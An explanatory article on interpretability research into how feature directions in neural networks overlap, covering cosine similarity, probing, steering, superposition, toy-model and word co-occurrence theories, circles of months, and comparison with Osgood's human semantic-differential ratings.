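# Graded associations between learned features in neural networks

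## What a feature is and how two features can be associated

A trained neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Some of these directions are partly aligned or partly opposed. In a language model, for example, the direction for "beautiful" may point partly the same way as the one for "kind" and partly away from the one for "cruel". A graded association is a relation like this between two concepts, with a strength and a sign rather than just being present or absent. The subject belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, though psychologists have measured similar associations in people since the 1950s.

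### Activations, features and directions

Most of the evidence comes from language models, networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied two open models from Meta. Each layer produces 3,072 numbers per token in the smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 8,192 in the larger one, Llama 3.1 70B. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which also has directions and angles.

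A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is about the sea" or "is kind". No definition is fully satisfactory. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has discovered but its makers have not. The paper leans towards the third definition, in which a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Studies of association need this broader definition because they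 compare features that researchers found by quite different methods.

A feature direction is the direction in activation space along which one reads or changes the feature's strength. The simplest way to get one is to subtract one activation from another. For each scale, Kozlowski and Boutyline took ten pairs of opposites (good and bad, great and terrible, and so on), subtracted the negative word's activation from the positive word's, and averaged the ten differences. The result is a semantic axis, a direction with "good" at one end and "bad" at the other.

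### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that reads a feature from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and co-workers trained probes on a small network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. The network and the kind of probe were the same, so a poor result can reflect a badly chosen feature as easily as a missing one.

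Steering changes a feature: researchers add its direction to the activation while the network runs, and watch what happens to the output. Kozlowski and Boutyline used the rule

w′ = w + α‖w‖f̂

where w is the activation, ‖w‖ its length, f̂ the feature direction scaled to length 1, and α the size of the push, which they set at 0.33. In their illustration they push "piano" towards "beautiful" and then look at whether the model calls the piano soft or hard.

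Both methods start from a feature that a person has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and the dictionary itself comes out of the training. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)W₁ + f₂(x)W₂ + …

with a constant b, directions Wᵢ and strengths fᵢ(x) that are never negative. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also the total strength in use, so most of the fᵢ stay at zero. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When the researchers held that entry at ten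 times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. An SAE may not be the only route to such a dictionary: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons give an equally sparse one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods all lean on one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it as a formula:

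h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ

The activation h for an input x is roughly a sum of feature directions wⱼ, each multiplied by the strength fⱼ(x) of its feature in that input. For a sentence about a kind sailor, the sum would include some of the "kind" direction, some of the "sea" direction, and the directions of any other features in the sentence.

In superposition, a network stores more features in an activation than the activation has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, so one active feature adds a little to the measured value of another. This effect is called interference.

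Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction can capture it. A cosine between directions therefore describes the relation between "kind" and "beautiful" better than the relation between Monday and Tuesday. The weak form survives, partly because it is so hard to refute. The formula also doesn't specify how well a later layer can recover each strength from the sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats that as a separate assumption, linear accessibility.

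### Four senses of "associated"

Researchers who call two features associated may have any of four measurements in mind.

The most common measure of association is the cosine similarity between the two features' directions. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The calculation uses no network inputs beyond those used to find the directions.

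The correlation of projections does need inputs. One takes a set of words, reads each word's position on both axes, and asks whether words that score high on one also score high on the other. If u and v are the two directions (at length 1) and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the sample, the correlation is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This correlation equals the cosine only when the activations spread out equally in every direction, which real activations do not. Whitening rescales the activations to remove correlations between dimensions, which makes the two measures equal. Without it, they can differ. For example, if the axes for "kind" and "small" are perpendicular, their cosine is zero, but the projections of kitten, lamb, tyrant and hurricane onto those axes will still correlate because the kind things on that list happen to be small.

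Co-occurrence is a property of the data, and one can measure it without a network by counting, for example, how often "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same passage. Words that often co-occur need not have a high cosine, since a network with enough dimensions can give each word a perpendicular direction, as Prieto and colleagues saw in small networks. Words that seldom co-occur can also have a high cosine. "Sofa" and "couch" seldom share a sentence because writers pick one of them, but they appear in similar contexts, so a network is likely to place them close together.

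Spillover, finally, is the effect of steering one feature on the model's judgement of another. Measuring it requires running the rest of the network, and a direction that a probe reads accurately may have little or no effect on later layers. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this with Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, on which "does A go with B?" is a lower rung than "does changing A change B?" Evidence on the lower rung is not enough to support a claim on the higher one. The cosine and the two correlational measures are on the lower rung, and spillover is on the higher.

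The choice of examples can also make these senses hard to tell apart. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction drawn from a finite set of contrasts may pick up other factors that vary along with the intended one. If the kind words in a list are also more formal than the cruel words, the "kind" axis will contain some formality. Its cosine with a "formal" axis will then rise because of the researcher's word list rather than the model's representation of kindness.

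### A cosine of 0.3, worked by hand

A two-dimensional example can show how the cosine between two feature directions determines how much a push along one moves the activation along the other. The first direction is u = (1, 0) and the second is v = (0.3, 0.954). Both have length 1 (for v, 0.3² + 0.954² ≈ 1), so their cosine is their dot product, 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.954 = 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

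Take an activation at (2, 1). Its reading along v is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.954 = 1.554. Now push it one unit along u, to (3, 1). The reading along v becomes 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.954 = 1.854, a rise of 0.3, although nobody touched the second feature on purpose. In general

(h + αu)·v = h·v + α(u·v)

so the shift along the second direction is the size of the push times the cosine. With a cosine of −0.3 the reading would fall by the same amount. Kozlowski and Boutyline's setting of α = 0.33 moves an activation of length 10 by 3.3 units, which would shift a second feature at this angle by about 1.

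Pushing along u − 0.3v instead of u cancels the side effect. The reading along v does not change, and the reading along u still rises by 0.91 per unit of α, 9% less than without the correction. Whether the correction is wise depends on whether the overlap was an accident or part of what the first feature means.

The arithmetic gives the shift in a reading, not the spillover in the model's answers, which depends on the later layers. The cosine also depends on the coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation changes the directions to (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.954), whose cosine is 0.53. If the next set of weights halves that coordinate to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Under such a change of coordinates, a steering vector and a probe's weights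 transform by different rules, so they are different kinds of object even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. Comparing them by angle therefore requires choosing a geometry. How much this matters depends on where one measures. Inside the attention mechanism, the network's design permits this kind of stretching at the vectors called queries and keys, so angles there are not properties of the model's function. That stretching does not change the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, which is where Kozlowski and Boutyline steer.

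### How much overlap chance produces

A cosine of 0.2 between two directions is large in a space with thousands of dimensions, although it would be small in three. If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions lies along the first coordinate axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and every square has the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of a chance cosine is therefore 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072 and 0.011 for d = 8,192. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random directions concentrate around 90 degrees at this rate, with a bell-shaped distribution. A cosine of 0.2 is about 11 times the typical chance size in the smaller Llama model and 18 times in the larger.

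For a single pair, a common threshold is three times the typical size of a cosine between random directions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this threshold because over 99.7% of random pairs fall within it. The threshold should be higher when searching through many pairs, because the largest cosine that arises by chance grows with the number of pairs. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest cosine will be near 0.06 among 32 random directions (496 pairs) and about 0.13 among a million.

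Real activations are not random, however, so comparing a cosine with 1/√d, the typical size for random directions, makes almost any result look stronger than it is. Raw activations tend to share a common offset, which makes unrelated items look alike, as *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes. Subtracting the activations of opposite words removes this offset, but the remaining variation is still spread unevenly across dimensions. If 100 dimensions carried nearly all the variation in equal shares, chance cosines would be around 0.1, and 0.2 would be unremarkable. A fairer baseline is a set of axes built the same way from randomly paired words.

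The baseline also weakens claims of independence. Lee and colleagues note that earlier reports that separable concepts have perpendicular directions became less convincing once critics observed that random directions are also nearly perpendicular.

### Noise from crowding, or stored meaning

Feature directions may overlap because the space is crowded. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can use these extra directions and tolerate the resulting "noise" or "interference". The interference does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs, and because the network's nonlinear steps can filter out weak signals. On the simplest version of this explanation, which particular pairs of features overlap has no meaning.

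In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) argue instead that features overlap because they go together in language and thought. They cite an old argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that perpendicular representations of related things would lose the automatic generalisation that makes overlapping representations useful. If the directions for "kind" and "gentle" are close, part of what a network learns about "kind" carries over to "gentle" without having to be learned again.

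Crowding alone should produce cosines close to the chance level, with signs that follow no pattern and different feature pairings in each new training run. Stored meaning should produce cosines well above chance, with signs that make sense to a human reader and pairings that recur across models. The size of a cosine is not enough to show which explanation is right, since an unbalanced word list or an uneven space can also raise it.

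An older piece of evidence for crowding is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but this interpretation was challenged in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and estimates from a preliminary audit that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single job is too loose. Even if Cammarata is right, his finding is about what individual neurons respond to, so claims about the angles between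 feature directions need separate evidence.

Different pairs of features can overlap for different reasons. "Kind" and "beautiful" may overlap because people tend to apply both words to the same things, while "kind" and "hexadecimal" may overlap slightly because the network had no perpendicular direction left.

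## Theory and small networks: why related features end up close together

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether two directions overlap because the space is crowded or because the features are related. Small networks avoid this difficulty because the researcher supplies the data, and so knows what every feature is and how often any two occur together.

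### Correlated features in toy models

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. The last step was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In some experiments the features came in correlated groups whose members were always present or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in photographs of animals. In others the groups were anticorrelated, so at most one member could be active at a time.

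Correlated features ended up perpendicular when there was enough room. When four features in two pairs were stored in two dimensions, the two features in each pair were at right angles. Six features in three pairs didn't have enough room for this, and partners lay side by side on a hexagon. When the features were active more often, partners merged, so the network stored their shared part, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. No pair merged while features were active in fewer than about 5% of inputs, and all three pairs had merged by about 25%.

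Anticorrelated features pointed in opposite directions. When feature A is active, its interference on feature B is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is correct because B is absent. If the features are correlated instead, B is probably active whenever A is, so positive interference on B does less harm than negative interference.

Even in these networks, where overlap is mostly harmful, the overlaps therefore follow the data. If two networks learn from similar data, crowding alone could give them similar pairings, so recurring pairings and sensible signs don't rule out crowding as the explanation. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) instead classify interference by why features share space. They call it incidental when the features rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might, and structural when the relations between the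 features matter, as with the days of the week.

In the toy networks, closeness is also only the second-best arrangement for correlated features, after being perpendicular. In a larger network, with two groups of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between groups. If language models worked the same way, the directions for "kind" and "beautiful" would tend not to overlap if the words often occurred together. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and their correlated features differed from words in one important way. Features in a group switched on together, but their strengths varied independently, so merging them always lost a good deal of information.

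### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues kept the network's design but replaced the artificial data with text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples is a list of ones and zeros showing which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This is called a bag of words because it ignores order and repetition.

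The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Every word i has a direction wᵢ in a space of m dimensions, and the compressed code is the sum of the directions of the words present. To reconstruct a word, the network takes the dot product of the code with that word's direction, adds a constant bᵢ, and applies a ReLU. Written out, the reconstruction is

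f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is not. The first term is the signal, which is the word's contribution to its own reconstruction. The second is the interference from all the other words.

If words occurred independently, the interference would be unrelated to fᵢ. The best solution would be to keep the dot products small and use a negative bᵢ to push the remaining interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. Only the signal would then help reconstruct fᵢ, so ‖wᵢ‖² would need to be about 1 for every word.

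Words in real text don't occur independently. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", and a fairly small number of such patterns accounts for much of the variation in which words appear. Data like these are approximately low-rank. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns in order of how much variation each one explains, and the best linear autoencoder with m dimensions keeps the top m. If those m patterns explained everything, then, measuring each fᵢ from its average, the interference would be exactly

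(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

which is the part of the right answer that the signal leaves out. Interference of this kind is constructive: the other words supply evidence about word i, in proportion to what they share with it.

The low-rank solution also has smaller weights. The sum of ‖wᵢ‖² over all words is m, the number of dimensions, compared with about n, the number of words, in the solution that filters interference out. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the low-rank total is a tenth as large. The average word then contributes only a tenth of its own reconstruction, and the other words provide the rest. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, therefore favours constructive interference. A tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than n, also favours it.

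The trained networks fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports, verbs and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, and adding weight decay brought them back. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters in a second collection of web text, and in a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that they trained to report which words had appeared so far.

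Comparing a word alone with the same word in context gives the best evidence that the interference helps. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost nothing. In real passages, the network's reconstruction of "Beatles" explained more than half of the variance, and the surrounding words made the reconstruction more accurate in 81% of the validation passages containing the word. The share was also 81% for "Christmas", which the network reconstructed at only about 0.2 when it appeared alone. When the words that usually accompany "Beatles" appeared without it, the negative constant and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal. The network can therefore use both mechanisms for the same word.

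A word's position can be informative even when the network has hardly stored the word itself. Words that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still clustered by meaning. In the 200-dimensional network, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate areas within a larger science cluster, although many of their words were only partly recoverable. A high cosine between two words may therefore reflect the words they occur with, even if the network cannot reliably tell the two apart.

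Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear decoder could recover. In an 800-dimensional network, with 0.5 as the threshold for success, it recovered the 522 most frequent words, which count as being in linear superposition. Another 4,073 needed the ReLU and count as being in non-linear superposition. The count is weaker evidence of constructive interference than the Beatles comparison. A word qualifies for linear superposition if a linear decoder recovers it and its direction overlaps at all with another word's, so a frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would also qualify.

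### Twelve months on a circle

The months of the year show how this produces graded associations. In WikiText, passages that mention January also mention December and February more often than August. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the entries for the twelve months in the data, the first two components arranged the months in a circle, in calendar order. A 1,000-dimensional autoencoder had learned directions for the months that formed the same circle.

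An idealised version is easy to work out. Place the twelve months evenly around a circle, 30 degrees apart. The cosine between two of them is then cos(30° × months apart):

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

Neighbouring months are strongly associated, months three apart are unrelated, and months six apart are opposed. The network doesn't have to learn each of these relations separately, because two components are enough to determine the relations between all 66 pairs of months.

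In the best linear autoencoder with two dimensions, each month's direction has a squared length of 1/6, so the twelve squared lengths add up to m = 2. In a passage set in midwinter, January might be 1 unit above its average, December and February 0.87 above, and so on round to July, 1 unit below. January's own contribution to its reconstruction is then 1/6. December and February together add 1/4. July adds another 1/6 because its value and its overlap with January are both negative, so the absence of July is evidence for January. The contributions from all twelve months add up to exactly 1, the correct value, and five sixths of that is interference from the other months. If a passage, such as a table of rainfall, mentions all twelve months equally, the contributions cancel.

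Two dimensions store the season well but the month badly. If December alone is one unit above average, this autoencoder reconstructs December at 0.17 and January at 0.14. The real network did much better. A linear decoder trained on its codes explained 98% of the variance in which months were present (R² = 0.98). A position on a circle would allow far less, so most of what distinguishes one month from another must be in other dimensions. The circle shows only the two strongest components.

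The circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a synthetic version with twelve features and cyclic correlations, the autoencoder with a ReLU learned the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposed pairs instead, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the associations disappeared. In the WikiText networks, the months lost their structure at a smaller network size than the Roman numerals from I to X did. Months are more frequent, so giving each of them a separate dimension becomes worthwhile at a smaller size. On this account, the strength of an association depends on how closely the words are related, how common they are, and how large the network is.

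### The same circle from a table of word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the circle follows from a table of word counts. The paper studies word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Methods such as word2vec learn these lists only from how often words appear near each other.

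The table has one entry for each pair of words:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The entry is 0 for a pair that appears together exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 for a pair that appears together three times as often as that, and −2 for a pair that never appears together.

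An eigenmode of this table is a pattern of scores, one per word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table and changes only in size, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the table. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that methods like word2vec learn approximately these top eigenmodes. A word's number in each dimension is its score on one eigenmode, multiplied by the square root of the size of that eigenmode's eigenvalue.

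How often two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the time between them, so moving every month one place round the calendar leaves their part of the table nearly unchanged. The eigenmodes of a table with this symmetry are waves. The slowest wave goes up and down once a year and comes in two versions, a cosine and a sine, which have the same eigenvalue. Plotting the months by their scores on these two gives a circle. The next pair of waves goes up and down twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle shape.

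Slow waves dominate because co-occurrence fades gradually with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially, and they proved that the nth wave then has amplitude

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades. The formula also shows how much a two-dimensional plot exaggerates. When σ is large, the squared amplitudes fall off as 1/n². Adding up all the waves then gives a cosine of about 0.54 for neighbouring months, −0.13 for months a quarter of a year apart, and −0.5 for opposite months, compared with 0.87, 0 and −1 on the circle. The order is nearly the same, but the associations are weaker.

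Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. Besides the circle of months, it predicts an open curve for historical years, since years don't repeat in a cycle, and smooth variation with location for US states. The embeddings showed all of these patterns. The curve for years has small kinks around the two world wars, which have so many articles that those years don't fit the pattern of the others. Activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, had similar shapes.

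### Associations without direct co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that seemed to produce the circle by setting every month–month entry in the table to 0, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. The experiment changed only these entries, although the abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order (excluding "May", for reasons given below). The dot products between the months came close to the original values of the entries that had been set to 0.

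The other words make this possible. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. December and January therefore resemble each other in their relations to thousands of words, even if the table contains nothing about the two of them together. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year t, and give each word i a peak season tᵢ:

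P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. In this model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month–month entries changes only 144 numbers regardless of vocabulary size, so with enough seasonal words, it has almost no effect on the top eigenmodes.

Ten strongly seasonal helper words were enough to put the months in the correct order. The table contained only these words and the twelve months, again without any month–month entries. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen" as helpers instead, the months came out in no clear order. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how closely they matched the month embeddings, so the ten are an especially favourable set. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

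Indirect links of this kind also explain the earlier example of "sofa" and "couch", but they depend on compression. In the theory's simplest case, embeddings with unlimited dimensions would reproduce the table exactly, including the deleted entries, and the months' embeddings would be perpendicular. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings keep the broad patterns and lose the exceptions.

The same approach works for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of "is-a" relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal). Words closer together in the tree co-occur more often. Nava and Wyart prove that if this were the only influence on co-occurrence, one of the strongest eigenmodes would separate the main branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones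 would separate birds from fish and then finer groups. Word embeddings matched these predictions much better than shuffled words did, and so did the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to predict the next word. An earlier theory of how networks learn categories, by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, found a similar order from broad to fine.

Kiho Park and colleagues had argued that the part of "bird" that goes beyond "animal" should be perpendicular to "animal", so that a model can change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings that they calculated from a simple curve relating co-occurrence to distance in the tree, so the arrangement need not have arisen because it is useful.

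### Is compression necessary?

Prieto and colleagues attribute this closeness to tight bottlenecks and weight decay, but related items can also end up close together without either. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In the main example, several separate paths lead outward from one central point. The training data showed only which points were direct neighbours, but the networks' embeddings put the two ends of a path close together, even when several steps separated them.

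Instead of using this arrangement, the networks could have given every point an unrelated direction and stored the connections in a separate lookup table. When the researchers froze the embeddings on small graphs, the networks learned such a table. In wide networks, two training steps were enough to learn the table, while the organised geometry took about 100. The geometry still appeared eventually, even when the networks had plenty of dimensions and were trained without weight decay or dropout (another common way to restrain a network).

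In a simplified two-layer network, the researchers traced the geometry to the ordinary training objective, which favoured the broad patterns in the graph without any added pressure. They did not settle whether the same is true of transformers. Bottlenecks and weight decay are therefore one sufficient cause of closeness, at least in autoencoders, and a very large model with room to spare need not keep its features apart.

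### Geometry that a task requires

Some geometry does not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, such as the word "cat", from value-coding features, which record a quantity, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Presence-coding features do not require any particular arrangement, so if they form a circle or a cluster, the likely cause is correlation in the data combined with limited capacity. Value-coding features produce shapes directly. If a network stores the latitude and longitude of every city, plotting the cities by those two numbers produces a map, whether or not the cities ever appear together.

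To demonstrate this, the researchers built two tasks with uncorrelated inputs. In one, a network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to classify the direction from one to the other as one of eight compass directions. In the other, a network learned modular addition, which here means adding two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Each pair occurred only once, so no city or number appeared regularly with any other.

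The first network learned a map of the cities. A linear probe trained on some of them predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The second network stored the sines and cosines of angles, which place the numbers on circles. Prieto and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these quantities. In one test, they kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the remaining dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their averages. In another, they replaced the value-coding directions with their averages and kept the rest.

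| | City directions, accuracy | Modular addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network unchanged | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Nearly all of the performance depended on a few directions. The shape in these networks comes from what the task requires, and a theory based on co-occurrence would not have predicted it.

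The distinction also affects what it means to push an activation along a direction. Pushing further along a presence-coding direction makes the feature stronger, whereas pushing further along a latitude direction changes which place the activation represents, eventually to one that doesn't exist.

### From small networks to large ones

Language models also have circles of months, and it is not obvious which explanation applies to them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They also changed activations along such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models worked out which day or month comes a given time after another. They concluded from the effects that the models use the circles to calculate, much as the small network does with its 113-hour clock.

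*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a closely related model, found evidence to the contrary. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model does represent the months in a circle at the word "August". But by layer 18 it has added 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and it converts 14 into February only afterwards. The researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

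To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from a month question into an unrelated addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum the theory predicts (14 for August plus six) or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Two month questions whose answer was March gave 3 and 15, depending on their underlying sums. A calculation around the circle would not have distinguished these sums. The circle of months in this model therefore seems to be a trace of word statistics that the arithmetic doesn't use, although other models or tasks may use it.

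The theories of word statistics have a similar limit when applied to large models. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, and could change the table of counts and observe the effect. For Gemma, they only compared shapes. The match is good evidence that the cause is the same, but testing this the same way would require retraining a language model on altered text.

They also tested months, years and places, whereas many of the associations that interest psychologists are between semantic axes such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. The theory does extend to these in principle. If every word has one vector, the dot product of the two axes is

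(kind − cruel)·(beautiful − ugly) = kind·beautiful − kind·ugly − cruel·beautiful + cruel·ugly

and in the simplest case each product on the right is an entry in the table of counts. The axes should lean the same way if "kind" keeps company with "beautiful", and "cruel" with "ugly", more than the crossed pairs do. With fewer dimensions, the indirect connections through other words would count as well.

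Language models differ from this account because they don't give each word a single vector. "May" is both a month and a verb, so its word embedding lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the circle's plane. Gemma also misplaces "May" when given the word alone, but when the word follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Nava and Wyart avoided the problem by excluding ambiguous words. "Kind" is also ambiguous, since "a kind of bread" has nothing to do with kindness. A table of counts cannot separate the two uses as a language model can.

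## Semantic scales in language models, compared with human ratings and steered

Psychologists measured the association between kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly decades before anyone looked for it in a neural network. Their standard method, the semantic differential, asks people to rate words on scales between two opposites. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum found that three factors accounted for nearly half of the variation in such ratings. Two recent studies looked for the same structure in language models, and also steered words along one scale to see whether the models' answers on other scales would change.

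### Three factors in human ratings

In the first of the 1957 analyses, 100 students rated 20 concepts, including "lady", "boulder", "sin" and "tornado", on 50 scales. Each scale had seven steps, for example from "extremely rough" through a neutral middle to "extremely smooth". This gave 2,000 ratings per scale, which Osgood and colleagues used to correlate every pair of scales. They pooled the concepts because ratings of a single concept can hide a relation between two scales. If everyone rates a tornado as both extremely cruel and extremely unpleasant, neither rating varies, so the correlation can't be calculated.

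Fifty scales form 1,225 pairs. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce all of these correlations. The first factor was evaluation (good or bad), which explained 33.8% of the total variance. Potency (strong or weak) explained 7.6% and activity (fast or slow) explained 6.2%. A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor:

| Scale | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
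|---|---|---|---|
| good–bad | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| kind–cruel | 0.82 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| strong–weak | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| fast–slow | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Multiplying two scales' loadings factor by factor and adding the products gives an estimate of the correlation between them. For good–bad and kind–cruel it is

0.88 × 0.82 + 0.05 × (−0.10) + 0.09 × (−0.18) ≈ 0.70

and for kind–cruel and strong–weak it is only about 0.06. This is the same calculation as a dot product. In effect, each scale is a direction in a space of three dimensions, and the directions of related scales lie close together.

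About half of the variance remained unexplained. Part of that was noise in the ratings, but some scales were only weakly related to any of the factors. Wet–dry, for example, shared only 3% of its variance with them.

The choice of scales also affected the result. The researchers asked about 200 students for the first adjective that came to mind after each of 40 nouns, and built most of the scales from the most common answers. Nearly half of the 50 most common adjectives were evaluative, which made a large evaluation factor more likely. The book says of factor analysis that "you only can get out what you put in". To check this, the researchers drew 289 pairs of opposites from *Roget's Thesaurus*, reduced them to 76 and collected new ratings. The first three factors were the same, and evaluation again explained about twice as much variance as either of the others.

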